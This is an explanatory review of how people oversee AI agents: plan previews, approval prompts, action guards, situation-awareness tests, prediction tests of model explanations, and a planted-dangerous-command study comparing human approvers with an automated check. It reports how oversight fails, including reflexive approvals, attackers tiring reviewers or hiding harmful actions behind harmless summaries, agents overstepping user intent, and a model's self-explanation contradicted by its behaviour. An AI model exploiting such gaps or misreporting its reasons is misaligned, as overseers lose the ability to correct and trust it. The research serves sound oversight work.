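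The two groups of studies differ in what people could do with the information. Mercado's participants could compare the agent's plan with facts that the agent lacked, but someone who reads a fluent reason for a medical or legal judgement often has nothing to compare it with. This probably explains part of the difference in results, though few experiments have tested it directly.

### Plans, previews, pauses and summaries

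An agent's interface has to support decisions before, during and after the work. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists five features: a preview of the plan, confirmation of risky steps, a way to pause or take over, an explanation of each action, and a preference for reversible actions. For example, the agent might draft an email instead of sending it, or move a file to a recycle bin instead of erasing it.

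A plan preview shows the manager what the agent intends to do but may show little about the consequences. "Remove obsolete files" could describe a harmless plan or a disastrous one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a command. A preview of consequences would identify the files the command selects, without changing anything, and report, for example, "This will permanently erase 214 files in 'Old scans'. No other copy exists." Software can produce this message from the command and the state of the drive, without relying on the agent's own description.

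In joint planning, the person changes the plan as well as approving it. The National Academies report describes an older version of this, the playbook. An operator picks a "play", a template for reaching a particular goal, and can restrict its details before delegating it. Experiments with unmanned vehicles found that playbooks reduced workload, even in situations that the plays did not fit well. The report warns that delegating at this high level may also reduce operators' awareness, because they queue up more tasks and follow each one less closely.

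Developers already make agents pause at certain decisions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's agent service could hand an action back to a person, who could then change its details or add missing information. The Consensus warns that attackers could tire reviewers with requests for approval, or hide a harmful action behind a harmless summary.

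Reading an agent's reasoning takes time too. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped it or gave up because there was too much. A summary of past behaviour can direct attention to the choices that mattered. Dan Amir and Ofra Amir proposed a way to select them in *HIGHLIGHTS* (2018), for agents that assign a value Q to each action a in a situation s:

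importance(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

If archiving a folder of duplicates has a value of 10 and deleting it has a value of 9, the choice hardly matters. If archiving a folder of contracts has a value of 10 and deleting it has a value of −90, the difference is 100, and a summary of the system's behavior should include that choice. In a study using the game Pac-Man, people who watched summaries made this way were better at judging how well different agents played than people who watched other clips.

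The method fails where the manager most needs it, because an agent that thinks old scans are worthless would give similar values to archiving and deleting them, and the summary would omit that choice. Agents built on language models also do not usually calculate such values. A separate system could look for important choices instead. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether monitors can find consequential choices that an agent did not bring to the user's attention, and whether they can point to evidence that the user can check.

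### Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI, an open-source research system from Microsoft, combines many of these features. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe a lead program, the Orchestrator, that first asks about anything unclear in the user's request and then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps or ask for changes, and work starts only when they accept the plan.

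The user can then watch the agent's browser, where animations show where it is about to act. They can pause the agent at any time, take over the browser and hand it back. If the Orchestrator needs a new plan, it prompts the user for approval again. Users can save a successful plan and reuse it for a similar task.

An "action guard" determines when to ask for permission. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, so a language model judges whether each click needs approval. This reduces the number of approval requests, but if the model misjudges a dangerous click, a person may never see it.

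The researchers tested the system on 162 questions with another AI model playing the user. When the simulated user had a human-written plan for each question, the share of correct answers rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. The agent asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. This shows that a little information from a knowledgeable user can be valuable, although the simulated user supplied the final answer itself in 18% of the tasks. The test does not show that people would notice the agent's mistakes.

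Twelve people then used Magentic-UI for an hour each. Many valued editing the plan, mostly to add their own preferences, but three were disappointed that the agent did not incorporate their changes. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while others preferred too many prompts to too few. Four wanted to suggest an alternative instead of only approving or rejecting an action. On three of the four benchmarks the researchers used, the median plan had only two steps, which leaves most of an agent's choices out of the preview.

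### An experiment on planning with an agent

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving people in planning improves their judgement and the result. The researchers assigned 248 participants to four groups. In one, the agent planned and acted alone. In the other three, participants could edit the plan, check and correct each action, or do both. Everyone worked on the same six simulated tasks, three chosen because the agent's initial plan was sound and three because it was flawed.

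| Task | Initial plan | Correct results: agent alone | Person edits the plan | Person checks the actions | Person does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Sound | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
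| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Neither kind of involvement significantly improved the average. Editing helped with the currency task, where the plan had an obvious fault, but worsened results on the alarm task because people damaged a plan that was already good. Checking actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. People who took part in planning and execution reported a higher mental load and less confidence.

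The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. Depending on the task and group, 79% to 97% of those who could not edit the plans trusted the flawed ones. Being able to edit did not make people's trust more accurate. Some of the trust in flawed plans was more reasonable than the researchers' scoring suggests, since the flawed credit card plan led to a correct result 78% of the time when the agent worked alone. But the currency plan never worked without editing, and at least 80% of those who could not edit it still trusted it.

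The currency plan shows how a plausible plan can mislead. The user wanted to make two transactions, and the plan put both in the same step. The agent turned each main step into a single action, so it carried out one transaction and missed the other. The plan looked complete if read as instructions for a person. Users could foresee the failure only if they remembered from the tutorial how the agent used its plans. A plan preview therefore helps people anticipate what a system will do only if they also understand something about how it works.

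Even with a high-quality plan, the agent produced a wrong result in 235 of 717 cases, usually because it filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action. He et al. suggest showing the predicted action beside each step, so that people can see what their edits will change. In the currency task, this would have exposed the problem by showing only one action beside a step that called for two transactions.

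The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old. Current agents would make far fewer of these mistakes, but the gap between a readable plan and its execution remains.

### Experiments on checking an agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, examined how well people find errors after an agent has finished. They began with the 12 people who had tried Magentic-UI. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

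A second study, also with 12 people, compared three summaries of the agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the percentages allow only a rough comparison. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which helps to explain the flowchart's low result, because a flowchart shows the steps but not whether the agent carried them out correctly.

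The researchers then built a new interface around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with it and four with a version of the original display. They were right 37 times out of 48 with the new interface and 35 times with the old one. They also identified wrong answers faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

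The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. They therefore caught no more errors with the new one, and their slightly better score came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. The study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and participants could search the web themselves, which may have reduced the difference. The rise in false confidence is worrying, though it is also uncertain with so few cases. The researchers suggest that rows of green tick marks may have contributed, since the interface ticked every requirement that the agent had recorded as met.

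Programmers seem to have a similar problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. On the shared drive, opening some of the scans that the agent called useless would test its judgement better than a general check, such as confirming that a fifth of the space is free.

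### When an agent departs from its plan

An agent sometimes has to change its plan, for example when a website is down or an archive is full. Pausing for every change would soon exhaust the user, but if the interface ignored changes, the user's approval of the original plan would be meaningless. In Plan-Then-Execute, participants could correct actions but could not revise the plan once execution had begun. Magentic-UI allows revisions, but its Orchestrator decides when a new plan is needed, so it may not detect that it has departed from the old one.

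Ordinary software outside the agent can check for some departures from a plan more reliably. Suppose a manager has approved a plan to archive files that nobody has opened for four years, and to delete nothing.

| What the agent tries to do | How the interface could respond |
|---|---|
| Archive a file that the plan covers | Let the command run |
| Archive a file that the plan does not cover | Let it run, mark the departure and offer to move the file back |
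| Delete a file | Hold the command, show whether another copy exists and offer to archive the file instead |
| Replace the plan | Show what has changed and wait for approval |

Participants in the Magentic-UI sessions asked for a clearer display of changes to the plan, and wanted to return to an earlier step, correct it and continue from there. On the shared drive, the software would also have to restore the files that the agent had moved since that step, which it could do only if it had recorded each move.

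The manager also needs a way to intervene without abandoning the whole job. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2025) says an intervention interface should let people look selectively at what the automation is doing, show them which interventions are possible, and let them start, finish or reverse an intervention quickly and easily. In his example, the owner of a self-parking car might pause it while children pass, steer it briefly herself, or tell it to keep further from a tree.

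In Herrmann's account, an intervention is temporary, and the automation clearly shows when it has resumed normal operation, so people can't forget to switch it back on. But a pause that ends by itself could be dangerous if the manager is still checking the scans, so a restriction on deletion should last until she removes it.

These checks work only if the plan is specific enough for the software to detect a violation. If the manager approves "archive old files" and the agent later starts treating files as old after two years instead of four, every command still appears to fit the plan. If the plan says four years, the software can check the date on each file and alert her to the first one that is too recent.

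## Measuring whether overseers can anticipate and understand

An alert about a file's date protects the file only if the manager notices the alert and knows what it means. The alert's designers can't tell from the alert itself whether a manager will do both, because they already know how the agent works. Researchers therefore test overseers, mostly with methods from aviation and from research on explaining AI systems.

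| Method | What a researcher would do with the office manager | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze probes | Pause the agent, hide the screen and ask questions | What she knows at that moment |
| Questions during the task | Ask while the agent runs and the screen stays visible | How quickly and accurately she can find the answer |
| Self-ratings | Ask her afterwards how well she followed the agent | How aware she felt |
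| Prediction tests | Show her new folders and ask what the agent would do with each | Whether she can anticipate its behaviour |
| Planted faults | Slip a harmful deletion in among the agent's requests | Whether she catches it |
| Usage logs | Count how often she rejects or interrupts the agent's work | What she does, but not whether she was right |

### Freeze probes, questions during the task and self-ratings

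Endsley introduced the best-known freeze-probe method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in 1988. A researcher stops a simulation at random moments, blanks the displays and asks factual questions. An air traffic controller might have to give an aircraft's altitude, name the two aircraft in conflict, and say which aircraft will leave her airspace next. The researcher then checks the answers against the simulator's records. The stops have to be unpredictable and the questions varied, or the controller could prepare by memorising a few values.

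Some critics object that a blank screen tests memory more than awareness. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids this by leaving the displays on and the task running. The researcher asks one question at a time, lets the controller put it off until she is ready, and records how long she takes to answer, since someone who is following the situation should know where to look even if she hasn't memorised every value. But answering adds to her work, and if she postpones questions when she is busy, the test mostly samples her quiet moments. A question can also draw her attention to a display she had been neglecting.

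*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared SAGAT and SPAM using 243 studies. Endsley defined a method's sensitivity as the share of studies in which it detected a difference the researchers expected, for example between a good display and a poor one. SAGAT's sensitivity was 94%, compared with 64% for SPAM and 73% for other questions asked during a task. SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well. SPAM interfered with the task in 40% of the studies that checked for interference.

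Endsley's comparison probably makes SAGAT look somewhat better than it is. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which covers 14 earlier reviews, explains that the 94% comes from 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended. Across all 152 SAGAT studies, the figure was 85.5%. The interference figure for SPAM comes from six studies out of 15, while none of 11 studies found that SAGAT interfered. Endsley also invented SAGAT, and Bakdash and colleagues disputed the correlations with performance in this meta-analysis. Even so, SAGAT has the most evidence behind it, and the 2026 review recommends it as current best practice.

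SAGAT may also suit AI agents better than aircraft. Researchers mostly use it in simulators because nobody can freeze a real flight, but they could pause an agent during ordinary office work without disturbing the files it is working on.

Self-ratings are cheaper because the same form works for any task. The most common is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which people fill in after a task. In its short form, they rate three things, and the researcher combines the ratings:

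awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

Suppose the manager rates her understanding of the agent at 5 out of 7 and her supply of attention at 6. If she rates the demand on her attention at 2, her score is 5 − (2 − 6) = 9. If she rates the demand at 6, her score falls to 5, although her understanding rating is the same. The score therefore partly measures how busy she was. Most of the studies in the 2026 review found no significant correlation between SART scores and people's answers to factual questions. People also tend to rate their awareness higher after a task has gone well.

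A more basic problem with self-ratings is that people can't report what they failed to notice. A manager who doesn't know that the agent has started deleting files will honestly say that she followed everything. Researchers can still compare self-ratings with the results of another test to find out whether overseers are overconfident.

### Sample questions about the shared-drive agent

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, propose using a test like SAGAT to find out whether an AI system's explanations work. They adapt Endsley's three levels to the system's behaviour. An overseer needs to know what the system did or is doing (perception), why it did so and what this means for its goals (comprehension), and what it will do next or would do in other circumstances (projection). In their example of a rover exploring another planet, an engineer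 might have to say during a pause how much charge the battery has, how much power the rover needs to reach its next stop, and whether it can get there and still carry out its scientific task.

The same approach gives questions for the office manager.

| Level | Question | How a researcher could find the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which folder is the agent working on? | Read the storage system's log |
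| Perception | Has it deleted anything, or only archived? | Read the storage system's log |
| Comprehension | Why has it marked "Old scans" for deletion? | On a copy of the drive, change one fact at a time, such as when someone last opened the folder, and see whether the agent still marks it |
| Comprehension | Does it put free space ahead of keeping records? | Give it folders on the copy where the two conflict |
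| Projection | What will it do with the next folder of scans? | Let it continue on the copy |
| Projection | What will it do if the archive fills up? | Fill the archive on the copy |
| Projection | What would have to change for it to keep "Old scans"? | Make that change on the copy |

The comprehension questions are the hardest to score because there is no exact record of an agent's reasons like the one a flight simulator keeps of altitude, and the agent's own account of them may be wrong. The researcher therefore has to establish the agent's reasons by experiment before marking the manager's answer.

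The projection questions may not have a single right answer, because an agent can behave differently each time. A researcher could restart the agent several times from the same point and ask the manager for a probability. One way to mark her forecast is the Brier score, on which lower is better:

Brier score = average of (forecast − result)²

The result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent archives such folders seven times in ten, a manager who gives archiving a 70% chance scores 0.21 on average. One who gives it 50% scores 0.25, and one who is certain of it scores 0.30. False certainty therefore gives her a worse score than admitting that she doesn't know.

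Sanneman and Shah stress that the questions should depend on what each person needs to know. The rover's engineer has to know about its battery, and the scientist has to know about the rocks. In the shared drive example, a technician might need to know how full the archive server is, while the manager only needs to know whether her files will fit.

Researchers have already used tests of this kind. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) describes one with three multiple-choice questions at each level, each with two to four possible answers. Someone guessing between two answers on each question will get all three right one time in eight, so a researcher needs many participants or many pauses to tell knowledge from luck.

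### Prediction tests

A prediction test directly measures what an overseer can anticipate. She sees an input, predicts what the system will do with it, and scores a point if she is right. In a forward test, she learns from some examples and then predicts the system's output on new ones. In a counterfactual test, she sees what the system did with one input and predicts what it would do if part of that input were different. For example, she might learn that an agent deleted a folder nobody had opened for four years, and then predict what the agent would have done if someone had opened the folder last week.

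*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed that predicting what a system will do and catching its mistakes are different abilities. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either how it weighed each fact or only its answer. All versions gave the same price for almost every apartment, so the display was practically the only difference between the groups.

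People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were the best at predicting its answers, but they were no better than the others at knowing when to follow it. The last apartment in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it by adding $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see this in the model's workings corrected the mistake less than people who could not.

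The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd apartment. When they added a note that the apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. People who could see the workings also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where everyone estimated the prices before seeing the model. The office manager could do something similar by deciding which folders matter before she reads the agent's plan.

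Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a system's output. They used two systems, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. They showed 32 students examples of a system's decisions and asked them to predict new ones. The students then saw explanations and made predictions again.

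The researchers compared five kinds of explanation and found clear benefits in only two cases. LIME, which estimates how much each fact contributed to a decision, raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the income task. A method that showed the most similar known case raised accuracy by nearly 10 points in counterfactual tests. With 20 comparisons, one false positive would not be surprising. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them, which is another reason to be wary of self-ratings.

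### Comparing predictions with and without the explanation

To measure whether an agent's explanations help a manager predict its actions, researchers need to test her both with and without them, because she may score well either way. If the agent archives 90 folders out of 100 and deletes the other ten, a manager who knows only that it usually archives can score 90% by predicting "archive" every time. If she scores 92% after reading the explanations, her score has improved by two points.

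Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the benefit as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For the manager, this is (0.92 − 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 0.2, so the explanations removed a fifth of her errors. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% would give the same result. A gain of 1 would mean the explanations made her predictions perfect, and a negative gain would mean they misled her.

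Even this measure can hide how well an overseer predicts harmful actions. A manager who always predicts "archive" is right 90% of the time but misses every deletion. If the two extra correct answers were both deletions, the explanations may have helped her save two folders. But her total would be the same if she had correctly predicted four deletions and wrongly predicted that two archived folders would be deleted. A test for overseers should therefore report accuracy on harmful actions separately.

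People can also score well without learning anything about the system if they can do the task themselves. Most systems are usually right, so someone who can tell whether a film review is positive can usually predict how the system will classify it. Hase and Bansal prevented this by using equal numbers of the system's right and wrong decisions, so that someone who always gave the true answer would score 50%.

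### Testing language models' explanations of themselves

Researchers have begun to test language models' explanations of their own answers by checking whether they help people predict how the models would answer related questions. Marvin Limpijankit and colleagues extended this method from yes-or-no questions to longer answers in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025). The explanations helped people predict how models would summarise news articles, but were much less useful for predicting the models' medical suggestions.

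Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested how well people and AI models could predict a model's answers to factual yes-or-no questions. Participants saw the model's answer to one question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted its answer to an altered version, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. Both groups predicted better when they also saw the model's explanation of its first answer. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker of two AI predictors, but by only about 15 for the stronger one, because it had predicted well without explanations. The benefit of an explanation therefore depends on who reads it, and a result from novices may not hold for experts.

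Mayne and colleagues ran a larger test on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models made decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and other AI models predicted what they would decide if one or two facts changed. Seeing the models' explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors, depending on the model. Predictors also did better with a model's own explanation than with one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

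Some explanations were badly misleading. For about 6% to 15% of the altered questions, every predictor that read the explanation got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and said it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. An overseer who believed the stated principle would have predicted that the model would again let the car continue.

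Explanations may help less with the open-ended work that agents do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports tests on models' mistakes and unusual behaviour when answering open-ended requests. The models' ordinary explanations did not help AI predictors. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves better, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the models' claims about which specific changes would alter their behaviour were often wrong. These tests are closer to the office manager's situation than tests of decisions about a short list of facts, though her agent would also give her a record of its actions.

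*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason for caution about explanations that look convincing. The researchers asked models to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models did this better. When the prompt included a rationale to guide the models, their edits looked more like those a person would choose but changed the decision less often.

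Most of these tests use AI models as predictors because people are slow and expensive, but an AI predictor may pass for reasons that wouldn't help a person. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave AI predictors only a description of a task, with no explanations or examples of the system's decisions. On several sets of texts, the predictors still matched the system more than 70% of the time. Always giving the true answer would have matched the system 50% of the time, so the predictors must also have anticipated many of its mistakes, presumably because the same texts were difficult for both. Adding explanations changed little.

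The researchers then hid the names of the categories, so that predictors had to work out what "Class 1" meant. The best explanation in this version named the category the system had chosen, which revealed what the label meant but not how the system decided. These studies therefore show how much information an explanation contains for another model, but a study of overseers still has to test people.

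### A dangerous command among harmless ones

People taking a prediction test have to think about what a system will do, which a busy overseer may not do at all. Researchers can plant a fault to test whether she catches a problem during ordinary work. Because they know where the fault is, every result is easy to score.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large study of this kind, published in August. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with its coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. The dangerous command did not run even if a tester approved it.

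Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. An automated check, which uses an AI model to review actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate did not change.

Adding a person to the automated check would have helped very little. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so the two together would have blocked 89.6%. The testers would have caught about 16 of those commands if their mistakes had been independent of the check's, so many of the same commands seem to have been hard for both to catch.

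Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it used the study to justify making the automated check the default in a product it sells. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no files of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing that someone was watching may have made them more careful. The drop from 17% to 5% might also be partly because people who click through quickly were more likely to reach the 50th prompt.

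The most important figure Anthropic left out is how often the testers and the check each blocked harmless commands. A person who rejects every command will catch all the dangerous ones but make the agent useless.

### Did the testers stop noticing, or approve more readily?

False-alarm rates would also help to explain why the testers got worse. In the terms of signal detection theory, they may have lost sensitivity or changed their response bias. The theory measures sensitivity as:

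d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here, hits are the share of dangerous commands she blocks, and false alarms are the share of harmless ones she blocks. The function z converts each share into standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. If d′ is 0, she blocks dangerous and harmless commands equally often and is only guessing.

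Suppose the testers wrongly blocked 3% of harmless commands early in a session. Then z(17%) is −0.95 and z(3%) is −1.88, so d′ is 0.93. How d′ changed later in the session depends on how their false-alarm rate changed.

| Assumption about later false alarms | Hits, early and late | False alarms, early and late | d′, early and late |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stayed the same | 17%, then 5% | 3%, then 3% | 0.93, then 0.24 |
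| They fell sharply | 17%, then 5% | 3%, then 0.5% | 0.93, then 0.93 |

The published figures fit two explanations equally well. The testers may have almost stopped noticing the difference between dangerous and harmless commands, or they may have been as able as before to tell them apart but more willing to approve everything.

Research on searching for rare objects makes the second explanation plausible. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed far more targets when only 1% or 2% of the images contained one than when half did. People missed more mostly because they became more willing to answer "nothing there"; their ability to see the targets did not decline. Anthropic's testers likewise saw dozens of harmless prompts before the dangerous one. But reading commands differs from searching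 a picture, and people can also stop reading altogether.

If the second explanation is right, a remedy that Wolfe and colleagues tested might help overseers. The researchers kept participants alert with short practice periods in which targets were common and participants learned whether they had been right. Anthropic could distinguish the explanations by comparing how often its testers rejected harmless prompts early and late in a session.

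The missing rates matter less for comparing people with the automated check. If the testers wrongly blocked 3% of harmless commands overall, their d′ was 0.78, and the check's d′ would have been that low only if it blocked about 67% of harmless commands. If the testers wrongly blocked 0.5%, the check would still have had to block about 40% to do as poorly as they did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier evaluation in which the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. Those data came from a different setting, but 0.4% is so far below 40% that the check almost certainly distinguished the planted commands from harmless ones better than the testers did.

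The check was less impressive on real mistakes. In the same evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 actions by the agent that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of these misses, it classified the action as risky but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic therefore advised careful people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

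### What usage logs can show

Usage logs avoid artificial settings because they record what people do in their own work. In ordinary use of Anthropic's coding agent, people rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more carefully than permission prompts, which they often approve by reflex.

This is plausible and consistent with the planted-command study, but the logs are not enough to establish it. A person may reject a good plan because she wants to add a preference, whereas most single commands are routine and deserve approval. If one prompt in 100 were dangerous, a perfect overseer would reject 1% of prompts. Someone who rejected 3% at random would look more careful in the log but would catch only 3% of the dangerous prompts. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to judge whether each prompt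 deserved approval as well as count the approvals and rejections.

Logs also leave out decisions that people have delegated in advance. Anthropic found that about half of the agent's command-line users had rules that automatically approved some commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. A user who has already approved the routine commands sees fewer prompts, and the remaining prompts may concern riskier commands. Her rejection rate could then rise without any change in how carefully she reads.

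Anthropic also looked for harmful actions, which is a more direct test of oversight than counting rejections. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, an AI model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for. But people chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions.

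### From test results to real oversight

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Zana Buçinca and colleagues directly tested whether success on a prediction test carries over to real decisions. In one experiment, people predicted what an AI system would say about the fat content of meals. In another, they judged the meals themselves with the system's help. The results of the first experiment did not predict the results of the second, and how much people trusted and liked the system did not predict how well they decided. Together with the apartment study, this is good evidence that a designer should not choose a display just because it helps people predict the system.

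Tests of situation awareness are also an imperfect guide to performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance. This is consistent with Endsley's view that awareness is separate from the decision that follows.

The right test depends on the overseer's job. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three jobs: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so that the pair does better than either alone. Freeze probes seem best suited to the first, because a person taking over needs to know the current situation. Planted faults test the second. To test the third, researchers must compare the pair's final result with what the person and the system each achieve alone.

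Oversight is harder to study because serious failures are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a researcher would have to record about 100,000 requests to observe 100 harmful ones. Planting faults solves this problem but makes faults more common than in real life, which may keep overseers more alert. Planted faults may also be easier to recognise, for example if the researcher uses a clearly dangerous command rather than an ordinary-looking request to clear a folder called "Old scans".

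Most studies also last no more than a few hours, so they can't show whether overseers learn their agent's weaknesses or become complacent over several months.

The participants are often not the people who would do the overseeing. The apartment study used online workers, Hase and Bansal used students, and many of the newer studies use AI models. The office manager knows more than any of them about her firm's files, has more to lose if the contracts disappear, and has other work to do. A firm could test her under more realistic conditions by planting errors in her normal work, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, and recording both how often she catches them and how often she rejects harmless requests. This would still test her only on dangers someone at the firm had already thought of.
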